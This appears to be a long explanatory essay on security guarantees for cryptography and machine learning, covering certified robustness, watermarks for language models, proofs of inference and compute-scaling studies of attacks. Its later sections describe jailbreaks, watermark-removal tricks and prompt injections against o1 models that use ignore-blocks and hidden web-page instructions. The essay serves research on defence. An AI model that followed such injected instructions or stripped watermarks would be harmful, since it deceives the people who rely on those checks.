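The new algorithms may also be broken. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on structured lattices, so a practical version of Anthropic's theoretical attack could break both a connection's privacy and its signatures. An organization that had spent ten years installing this pair, in a form that takes another ten years to remove, would then be no better off than it is with RSA today. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the ability to switch algorithms has become the real measure of readiness.

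Vought's memorandum says that this ability, called cryptographic agility, requires programs to read the choice of algorithm from a settings file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new release. Software libraries should accept new algorithms as plug-ins, and the systems that store keys should handle several types of key. Agencies also need an up-to-date inventory of which systems use each algorithm, so that they know where to replace it. The June order tells the cybersecurity agency CISA to publish, by March 2027, the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials" that would let software compile such inventories automatically.

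If two computers can negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker between them may alter their messages so that both settle on the weakest one they support. The Logjam attack, published in 2015, did this to force connections down to 512-bit keys that some servers still accepted for compatibility with old export rules. The ability to switch algorithms is therefore safe only if administrators also disable the ones they no longer trust.

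A replacement must also exist before anyone needs it, and it should rest on different mathematics. HQC could replace ML-KEM, adding about 4,400 bytes to each key exchange. SLH-DSA could replace ML-DSA wherever users can tolerate slow signing and signatures at least three times as large. Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA suit software updates from the start, since a few extra kilobytes hardly matter in a large download and the key that verifies the signatures may be impossible to change. The NSA already recommends a simpler kind of hash-based signature for updates, which requires the signer to track which one-time keys it has used.

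## Could a machine-learning system be secure against every attacker with a limited budget?

Cryptographers can define exactly what it means to break a scheme such as ML-KEM, so they can estimate how much computing that would take. People also attack machine-learning systems, for example by altering a picture so that a content filter lets it through, or by wording a request so that a chatbot gives instructions it should refuse. Researchers have tried to prove comparable security guarantees for these systems, mostly for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes.

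### A security game for classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn noted in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that ordinary models correctly labelled more than 95 percent of a standard set of small photos. When an attacker could change every pixel by around 1 percent, even models with the best defence of the time got less than 50 percent right.

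*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of attack as a security game like the one in Section 1.

1. The challenger draws labelled examples at random and trains a classifier on them.
2. The challenger draws one more example, such as a photo with the label "cat", and gives it to the adversary.
3. The adversary may query the classifier and draw further examples, and then submits an altered version of the photo.
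4. The adversary wins if the altered version differs from the original in at most b places and the classifier gives it a label other than "cat". If the classifier rejects the photo as tampered with, the adversary loses.

The game limits both the size of the change and the adversary's running time. An adversary also wins if the classifier mislabels the unaltered photo, so the baseline chance of winning is the classifier's ordinary error rate. A classifier that mislabels 3 percent of ordinary photos is secure in this sense if no polynomial-time adversary can win with probability more than negligibly above 3 percent.

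In the encryption game, the challenger knows which message it encrypted, so it can tell who won. This is harder in the image-labeling game, because the correct label for an altered photo is whatever a sensible person would call it, and nobody has a formula for that. The game therefore assumes that a small enough change never alters the correct label. This is reasonable for tiny changes to pixels, but it doesn't help with a chatbot, whose users can type anything and whose answers can be acceptable in many different ways.

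A model often has nothing like a cipher's secret key. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has everything the model's owner has. If the model classifies images, the attacker can then calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the image step by step until the label changes.

### Certificates from random noise

One response is to prove that a model's output cannot change when its input changes by less than a stated amount. This is called certified robustness, and the most widely used way to achieve it for large models is randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to every pixel of the input, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than the following radius can alter that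 answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

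Suppose σ = 0.5, and 90 percent of noisy copies get the label "cat" while 10 percent get "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof shows that, of all classifiers with these probabilities, the easiest to fool has a straight boundary between "cat" and "dog", perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the photo. If 90 percent of noisy copies land on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64. Moving the photo that far puts it on the boundary, where half the copies land on each side and the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same probabilities needs at least as large a push. Because the classifier could be the one that is easiest to fool, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

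This guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, provided the change stays within the radius. Just outside the radius, an attacker with a laptop may succeed. In this respect smoothing is more like the one-time pad than AES, whose security depends on the attacker's computing power being limited.

The guarantee takes computing time because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The defender estimates it by sampling and accepts a small chance, typically 1 in 1,000, that the certificate is wrong. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Certifying a radius of 6σ would take about 7 billion copies. The number of copies grows faster than exponentially as the radius rises relative to σ, and raising σ instead makes the pictures harder to recognize. A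 cipher's designer, by contrast, can double the attacker's work by adding one bit to the key, which takes almost no extra computation.

### How far certificates reach in practice

Researchers usually test certificates on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They report certified accuracy, the share of photos that the model labels correctly with a large enough certified radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) tested an existing system that uses an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 52 percent, compared with 37 percent for Cohen and colleagues' 2019 system.

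*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by using a network in which no layer can enlarge a change to its input, so the output never changes by more than the input does. Suppose such a network decides between two classes by whether a score is above zero. If the score is 0.8, no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can reverse the decision. A single run of the network therefore gives a guarantee that holds with certainty. Earlier networks of this kind were small, but this one has two billion parameters and raised the method's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 14 to 22 percent.

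| System | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with noise removal, tested by Sun and colleagues | 74% | 52% |
| Network that can't enlarge changes, Hu and colleagues | 41% | 22% |

A radius of 1.0 is very small. An attacker could change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. If the change were spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in a typical ImageNet photo, each value would change by less than one level. Larger radii require more noise. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the noise-removal system with σ = 0.5 could not certify any photo at radius 2.0. With σ = 1.0 it certified 24 percent, but its accuracy on unaltered photos fell to 56 percent. They reduced this trade-off between radius and accuracy by choosing the noise level separately for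 each photo, which took about 60 percent more computing.

Certificates are also slow to compute. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photos with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Each photo takes nearly two minutes and costs about 10 cents at Section 4's rental price. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 53 seconds per photo with 10,000 copies. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the sampling.

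Smoothing works poorly when the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that the noise must then grow with the square root of the number of pixel values. For an image with 150,528 values, whose square root is 388, withstanding a change of 8 brightness levels everywhere would take noise of around 3,100 levels, ignoring a factor that depends on how decisive the vote is. Pixel values range only from 0 to 255, so that much noise would hide the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) finds the same growth for a broad class of noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that the barrier applies to any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a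 correct label under noise, so overcoming it would require other information about the model.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75 percent of the time. Every photo given to this classifier gets a certificate, including photos that an attacker has already altered. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" to users who don't know this. The objection is correct about deployed systems, but a certificate still has some value there. If the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius, the model would have given the same answer to the original photo. But nobody can hold an attacker to that limit. Rotating the photo, for example, changes most of its pixels by far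 more.

Language models are harder to certify because text consists of separate words and characters. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual kind of noise has no clear meaning for such inputs. The SmoothLLM method instead changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. It came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

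*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rates of two known kinds of attack fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a certificate that allows for some remaining chance that an attack succeeds, estimated from measurements of known attacks. A new jailbreak that tolerates more changes could therefore invalidate the certificate.

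### Protecting a classifier with signatures

Limiting the attacker's computing power might make stronger guarantees possible for classifiers, as it does for encryption. Garg and colleagues proved that it does so for some specially constructed tasks. They start with any classifier that labels ordinary images well but has adversarial examples. In the new task, each input contains an image, a digital signature on it, and the public key for checking the signature. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise labels the image as the original classifier would.

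Suppose the attacker may change 1,000 bits of the input, and a signature is 400 bits long. An attacker who alters the image needs a new matching signature, which no polynomial-time attacker can forge. Altering only the signature doesn't help, because the image and its correct label stay the same.

The attacker might also replace the public key with one whose secret key they know, and then sign the altered image. To prevent this, the input stores the public key in an error-correcting code with enough redundancy for the classifier to recover the original key even after 1,000 bits have changed.

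An attacker with unlimited computing power can still win by altering a few bits of the image and trying all 2^400 possible signatures until one is valid, all within the 1,000-bit limit. The classifier is therefore about as vulnerable to this attacker as the original, while a polynomial-time attacker can exceed the ordinary error rate by only a negligible amount. Garg and colleagues also built a task for classifiers that must always give a label, such as one reading road signs. On this task, a polynomial-time attacker almost never wins, while an unlimited one wins about half the time.

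All of the construction's protection comes from the signature, so it doesn't make a classifier any better at recognizing images. Ordinary photos and sentences don't have a signature. A camera could sign its photos, which would reveal later editing, but it would also sign a photo of a road sign that someone had altered with a sticker.

Security also depends on the limit on changed bits. Each input has its own key pair, so an attacker who may submit anything can create a new pair and sign any image. Someone typing a prompt into a chatbot is similarly free to submit anything.

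Garg and colleagues left open whether limits on attackers' computing power can help with practical problems such as image classification. These limits don't help with some kinds of data. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, two members of the same team, had shown that if the parts of an input are statistically independent, polynomial-time attackers can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of those parts. Garg and colleagues also proved that if a task's examples are easy to generate, computing limits can protect an otherwise vulnerable classifier only if some NP problems are hard on average. These guarantees therefore depend on the same kind of unproved assumption as encryption.

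### When robust classifiers are too hard to find

A robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task in which a simple rule labels ordinary inputs correctly but fails when they are changed slightly. A robust rule also exists, and a fairly small number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data would need exponentially many averages to find it. Most standard training methods, including the one used for neural networks, learn this way.

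In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues extended the result to every efficient learning algorithm, under the standard assumption that factoring is hard. Their task uses the Blum-Blum-Shub generator from Section 2. Inputs in one class are a 0 followed by the generator's output, and inputs in the other are a 1 followed by truly random bits. Reading the first bit is enough to classify ordinary inputs. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to tell the generator's output from random bits, which is infeasible under the assumption. Someone who knows a secret trapdoor can tell them apart, so a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples.

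Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that this robust classifier is efficient only if the number of bits the attacker can change stays fixed as the input gets longer. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, they used error-correcting codes to build tasks whose robust classifiers tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits but are infeasible to learn. They also built tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently.

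Degwekar and colleagues also proved that, conversely, if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one, the task provides a one-way function, and therefore secret-key encryption. Some such tasks would even provide a weak form of public-key encryption. The researchers would be very surprised if natural tasks such as sorting photos yielded cryptography, so they suggest that robust classifiers for these tasks can be found efficiently if they exist, and that the right algorithm just hasn't been discovered yet.

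This gives only limited reason for optimism. Under the theorem, a task is hard only if a single attack procedure defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn. Image recognition might not meet that condition and still be too hard for any practical training method. A polynomial-time algorithm can also require far more computing power than anyone has.

Computational hardness can also help attackers. Someone who trains a model can use cryptography to plant flaws that no efficient inspection will find. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hardness also limits how well filters can screen a language model's prompts and answers.

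### Attack or defence at a quadratic cost

Some newer results let the attacker submit any input that is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one, with no limit on the size of the change. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every classification task a model can learn has at least one of three things: a defence, a watermark that proves who owns a model, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary but fool every model trained within a given budget.

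*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a simple example of such an attack. Each input has a public key, a plain bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits match, so a model can learn to copy the plain one. The attacker picks the plain bit at random. Every model is then wrong about half the time, and none can detect the change, because comparing the two bits would require breaking the encryption.

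They also showed that the watermark is unnecessary if one side has a large enough budget. For every classification task that is easy enough to learn, a party with about S logic gates can build either an attack that beats every defender with fewer than about √S gates or a defence that beats every attacker of that size. The proof uses a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which each side does best by choosing at random among several strategies. If the game favours the defender, the defence combines a trained model with a second opinion from the defender's best mix of strategies. This defence does have a secret, because a private coin toss decides which of two checks to apply to each input.

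A defender therefore needs roughly the square of the attacker's budget. At Section 4's prices, an attacker can buy 2^60 operations for about $1, while the matching defence would take 2^120 operations and cost about $1 quintillion. In cryptography the defender has the advantage, since finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^128 times as much work as encrypting a block. But the theorem only gives a sufficient budget, and some tasks need far less. Głuch and colleagues showed that if the rules a model must choose between are simple enough, an affordable defence works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

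A defence also guarantees less here than it does in cryptography. With one choice of settings that Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss list, the defence guarantees that either the attacker causes errors on at most 25 percent of inputs, or the defence flags the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs from the ordinary rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. By Section 2's rule for detecting a small advantage, noticing a difference that small could take around 400 million inputs.

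The defence relies on comparing two labels, so the proof does not extend to generative tasks such as answering questions, where two different answers can both be correct. Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence in the form of a fixed, published model when one side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

In that task, each question is a point in a long calculation that more processors cannot speed up, and a correct answer is a point further along. The attacker gives the model a question, submits the answer as the next question, and repeats this until the model reaches the end of what it could have computed in training and makes a mistake. Encryption hides from the model how far along a question is.

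A defender that keeps calculating after it receives the question can still answer correctly, using about the square root of its training budget. This proves that extra computation while answering can make a system more robust, as other researchers have observed in experiments with language models. However, the defender in the proof runs a separate calculation and doesn't use the trained model, so the proof doesn't explain why a model that reasons for longer would be harder to fool. Researchers don't yet know whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence when one side has a quadratic or larger polynomial advantage.

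## Which guarantees in machine learning already rest on cryptography?

Researchers have proved precise guarantees for four goals in machine learning by giving the defender a secret or a proof to check. The goals are marking the text a model writes, proving which model produced an answer, showing a customer that a trained model is good, and computing a statistic without exposing anyone's data. These goals are easier to define than a classifier's resistance to altered inputs, which is hard to guarantee partly because nobody can define exactly which answers are right and partly because a model often has no secret.

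### Watermarks that only a key reveals

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a detector recognize a model's output. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines an undetectable watermark with a game like the one for encryption. The adversary sends any prompts to a system that is either the ordinary model or the watermarked one, and may also query the ordinary model directly. The watermark is undetectable if every polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible advantage in telling which model the system is. Such a watermark can't noticeably lower the quality of the text, because the adversary could detect the drop. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that several well-known earlier schemes fail this test.

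A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random according to those probabilities. In Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, each token is written as a string of bits, so the model picks one bit at a time.

1. The model picks its first bits in the ordinary way, until the probability of picking exactly those bits has fallen to 1/2^λ, where λ is the security parameter. This opening is very unlikely ever to occur again, so it can identify the response.
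2. For each later bit, a function combines the secret key, the opening and the bit's position to produce a number u between 0 and 1. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell these numbers from random ones.
3. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, the program outputs 1 when u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. The bit is therefore 1 with probability p, as it should be.
4. The detector has the key but doesn't need the prompt. It recomputes each u and adds ln(1/u) to a score if the bit is 1, or ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. It doesn't know where the opening ends, so it tries every possible place.

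In text written without the key, each bit adds 1 to the score on average. In watermarked text, the average is higher because 1s tend to occur where u is small and 0s where u is large. The average is 1.69 if p is 1/2, but only 1.06 if p is 0.99.

The watermark therefore needs randomness (entropy) in the model's choices. A model asked to recite the alphabet has only one sensible answer, and any mark would visibly change it. This limit applies to every undetectable scheme. If a scheme marks responses with only t bits of entropy, an attacker can detect the mark with work exponential in t.

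The detector raises an alarm when the score for n bits exceeds n by λ√n, or λ standard deviations. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* that realistic text has about one bit of entropy per word. Each GPT-4 token takes 17 bits to write. Counting each word as one token, a detector with λ = 128 would need about 580,000 words. A threshold of six standard deviations would reduce this to about 1,300 words after the opening, with around two false alarms per billion starting positions tried.

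The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Some assumption is usually necessary, because an attacker with unlimited computing power can collect a moderate number of responses and test every possible key on them. No assumption is needed if the key is made of random numbers that the model uses only once each, as in the one-time pad.

The guarantee doesn't stop people from removing the watermark. If users can choose how a response begins, an attacker can request a response, keep only its first token, ask the model to continue from there, and repeat. Each request starts a new response, so the attacker collects only unmarked openings. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that this works against every undetectable scheme. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, the attack would have raised the price of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to $960. A cheaper attack is to ask for an emoji between every two words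 and then delete the emojis.

### Watermarks that survive editing

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later introduced pseudorandom codes, which make watermarks harder to remove. A pseudorandom code produces bit strings, called codewords, that look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognize them even after many of their bits have changed.

The program embeds a codeword by using the codeword's bits to help choose the bits of the text. Suppose the next bit of text should be 1 with probability 0.3. If the codeword's bit is 1, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and if it is 0, the program always outputs 0. Because the codeword looks like a series of fair coin flips, the overall probability of a 1 is still 0.3. The text then matches the codeword more often than it would by chance, and the detector treats every mismatch, including those caused by later edits, as an error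 to correct.

Early pseudorandom codes hid a pattern in small groups of positions, for example by making the number of 1s in each group usually even. The groups had to be small so that errors wouldn't destroy the pattern, but an attacker can search for small groups. In one image watermark, each group has three positions, so an attacker can find the key with about n^3 tests for a codeword of n bits. If n is 16,384, that is about four trillion tests, far too few to stop a determined attacker.

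Christ, Golowich and colleagues avoid small groups. They take an ordinary error-correcting code, secretly shuffle the positions and relabel the symbols at each position, and add random noise. Undetectability depends on a new conjecture that the resulting codewords look random to any efficient attacker. For some codes, leaving out any one of these steps makes the codewords recognizable. The watermark survives changes to a fixed share of the text, including insertions and deletions, even if the attacker knows the key and has unlimited computing power. A company could therefore publish the key so that anyone can check for the watermark.

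But the edit limit may be very low. The share of edits the proof allows shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides that share by about 128. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) still calls the theory of such codes under edits "far from satisfactory". No watermark can survive an attacker who can write an equally good response from scratch.

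### Proving which model answered

A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the provider ran a smaller one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that let the customer check this with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that stops the provider from changing them later. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer checks that the commitment belongs to the promised model and that the proof is valid, without seeing the weights.

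Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. Suppose the provider claims that 2^20 products, about a million, add up to a certain total. A method called sumcheck tests this claim in 20 rounds. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial, and the customer checks that it agrees with the previous claim and replies with a random number. This produces a new claim, about a sum with half as many terms.

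If the total is wrong, every later claim is also wrong unless, in some round, the customer's random number is one of at most two unlucky values. With about 2^255 numbers to choose from, the chance of this in 20 rounds is at most 40 in 2^255. At the end, the customer needs only a few values calculated from the weights and the other data, and the provider proves that these match the commitments. For functions that are hard to express as sums and products, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

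Producing these proofs takes much longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues collected the figures in the table, except the one for Llama-2-7B, which comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems differ in their security levels and settings, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | What the provider proves | Time to produce the proof |
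|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | a whole generated text | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | a whole generated text | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds per token |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | one run of the model | 388 seconds |
| 13 billion | one run on 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| 3 to 13 billion | one step of fine-tuning | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | generated text | 0.019 seconds per token |

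Generating the fine-tuning proofs takes about a thousand times as long as running the step itself, but checking them is much faster. A customer can check the 183-kilobyte Llama-2 proof in 2.36 seconds. The Gemma 4 figure comes from a vendor, Attestable, whose system is about 20 times faster per token than the 13-billion-parameter system. At 53 tokens a second, the provider could prove an answer faster than most people could read it. *NanoZK* (2026) saves time by proving each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, and uses hashes to link the layers.

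The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes far less time. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run in about 6 milliseconds and reveals only a sample, which the customer checks in about 12 milliseconds. But this kind of check can miss cheating that affects only values outside the sample.

A provider with limited computing power could get a false proof accepted only by breaking the commitment or by being extremely lucky. Many commitments rely on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break, while others need only a secure hash function.

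A valid proof shows that the model ran as promised, but not that its answer is true or safe. The model could still give dangerous advice or have a hidden flaw that its trainer planted. The proof also applies to the version of the model that the provider committed to, whose weights are typically rounded to suit the proof system.

### Checking that a trained model is good

Proving that training followed the agreed procedure has a similar limitation, because the data may have been skewed or the procedure may have produced a poor model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead lets a company prove how well a committed model scores on inputs that an auditor chooses. For 512 tokens, the proof takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

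Measuring a classifier's error rate takes only a few labelled examples, but the result doesn't show whether a better model was possible. An error rate of 15 percent could be good or bad, depending on how hard the task is. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies whether a customer with little data could check a classifier's quality with help from an untrusted company. The customer should accept the classifier only if its error rate is close to the lowest that any classifier of a given type can achieve.

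Some classifiers label every number below a cutoff 0 and every number above it 1. The company can prove that no cutoff does well by pointing to two groups of examples. Suppose 14 percent of all examples are low numbers labelled 1, and another 14 percent are higher numbers labelled 0. A cutoff that gets any of the low group right must get the whole high group wrong, so every cutoff has an error rate of at least 14 percent. A classifier with a 15 percent error rate is therefore nearly the best possible of this kind. To check this, the customer only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups.

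Learning a good classifier with d separate cutoffs takes about d examples, but the customer needs only about √d to check all the company's claims at once. For a million cutoffs, the customer needs roughly 1,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. After the check, the customer can be confident that the error rate is at most slightly more than twice the lowest possible.

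Another protocol saves computation. Researchers believe that some functions are infeasible to learn from random examples alone, so the learner has to request labels for inputs it chooses. The customer has the company obtain these labels, but mixes in inputs whose labels the customer can already work out from random examples. The company doesn't know which inputs these are, so it risks getting caught if it lies.

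These guarantees hold even if the company has unlimited computing power, because they depend on the customer's private examples and random choices. The examples must represent the data that the classifier will meet in use. Verification doesn't always save examples, since Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a type of classifier that takes about as many to check as to learn. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds more functions that are easier to check than to learn, but they are still mathematical functions far simpler than a language model.

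### When weaker privacy gives better answers

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's record. A procedure M has this property if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person's record raises the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. Developers can train a differentially private model by limiting each example's influence on every update and adding random noise. The privacy guarantee holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

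Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, weakened the definition of differential privacy so that its inequality must hold, with a negligible δ, only for tests that an attacker can run in polynomial time. This rarely helps when one trusted organization holds all the data. Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy*, found the first task in that setting that is possible only under the weaker definition, but they designed the task to separate the two definitions and relied on strong cryptographic assumptions.

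The weaker definition helps much more when two organizations don't trust each other. Suppose two hospitals each have a yes-or-no entry for the same million patients and want to know how many entries differ. A trusted third party could count the differences and add noise, giving an average error of about 1 at ε = 1. Without one, the hospitals can randomly flip some of their own entries before sharing them. *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Alabi and Khabiboulline, 2026) analyses such a method, whose average error would be at most about 960. With ordinary messages and privacy against unlimited attackers, the error must grow roughly with the square root of the number of entries.

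If attackers have limited computing power, the hospitals can use encryption to imitate the trusted third party. They compute the noisy count together without seeing each other's entries, and the error no longer depends on the number of patients. The general method requires oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver learns only one, without the sender finding out which.

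*Mildly Accurate Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) proves that high accuracy requires this assumption. Any protocol whose error is reliably below about n^(1/6) could itself be used to build oblivious transfer. Ignoring constants, that threshold is 10 for a million entries. Alabi and Khabiboulline showed that quantum messages can achieve a small error without this assumption, but only if both sides return the messages undisturbed. A dishonest hospital could measure the first message, quit, and learn something about the other hospital's patients.

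The computational version is riskier for records that must stay private for decades. An attacker who keeps the encrypted messages could recover the patients' entries if someone later breaks the encryption, as with recorded web traffic (Section 9). Entries that a hospital randomly flipped before sharing stay protected however powerful computers become.

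## Can the cost of attacking an AI system be measured where it cannot be proved?

A cipher's designer can greatly increase security with little extra computation. Encrypting with a 256-bit AES key takes only about 40 percent more work than with a 128-bit key, because AES-256 has 14 rounds instead of 10, but trying every key takes 2^128 times as long. For AI systems, the proofs in Section 10 cover only small changes to an input or specially constructed tasks. Researchers can still put more effort into a defence, attack the result, and measure how much more work the attack takes.

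### Doubling both budgets

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the computation needed to attack classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In one task, the classifier decides whether an email is spam. The attacker adds ten meaningless tokens to the end of an email and keeps changing them, using the model's weights to pick promising changes, until the classifier misclassifies it. The defender uses adversarial training: they attack the model, add the altered emails to the training data with their correct labels, and train it again.

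At first, an attack that used a millionth as much computation as the model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as one such attack, it succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The defender does this training only once, while the attacker in this experiment has to repeat the computation for every email.

But the computation the attacker needed grew more slowly than the defender's. Suppose the computation an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate is proportional to D^s, where D is the computation the defender uses for adversarial training. If s is 1, doubling both amounts leaves the success rate unchanged. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. If s were 1/2, the defender's computation would have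 to grow with the square of the attacker's, as in Section 10's quadratic defence.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. With adversarial training, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it.

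That forecast assumes the attacker keeps using the kind of attack the defender trained against. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker put the tokens slightly before the end of the text, but no model was reliably protected when the tokens were at the beginning. A longer AES key, by contrast, slows exhaustive search whatever order the attacker tries the keys in.

### Letting the model think longer

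A defender can also use more computation each time the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason step by step before they reply. In one test, the model received an arithmetic problem and a block of text it was told to ignore. The attacker filled the block with wrongly answered problems, for example giving 42 as the answer every time. Adding examples made the attack work more often, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The result was similar when the attacker hid instructions in web pages.

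More reasoning did not help much against a program that reworded harmful requests, because reasoning helps a model apply a rule but can't make an ambiguous rule precise. The program usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

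| Reasoning level | Share of prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest roughly doubled the number of attempts an attack needed, about the same effect as adding one bit to a key. But the defender has to run the extra reasoning on every request, including those from honest users.

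The protection from longer reasoning also depends on the model and on what the attacker can access. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that longer reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it also protected smaller open models, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could access the reasoning steps.

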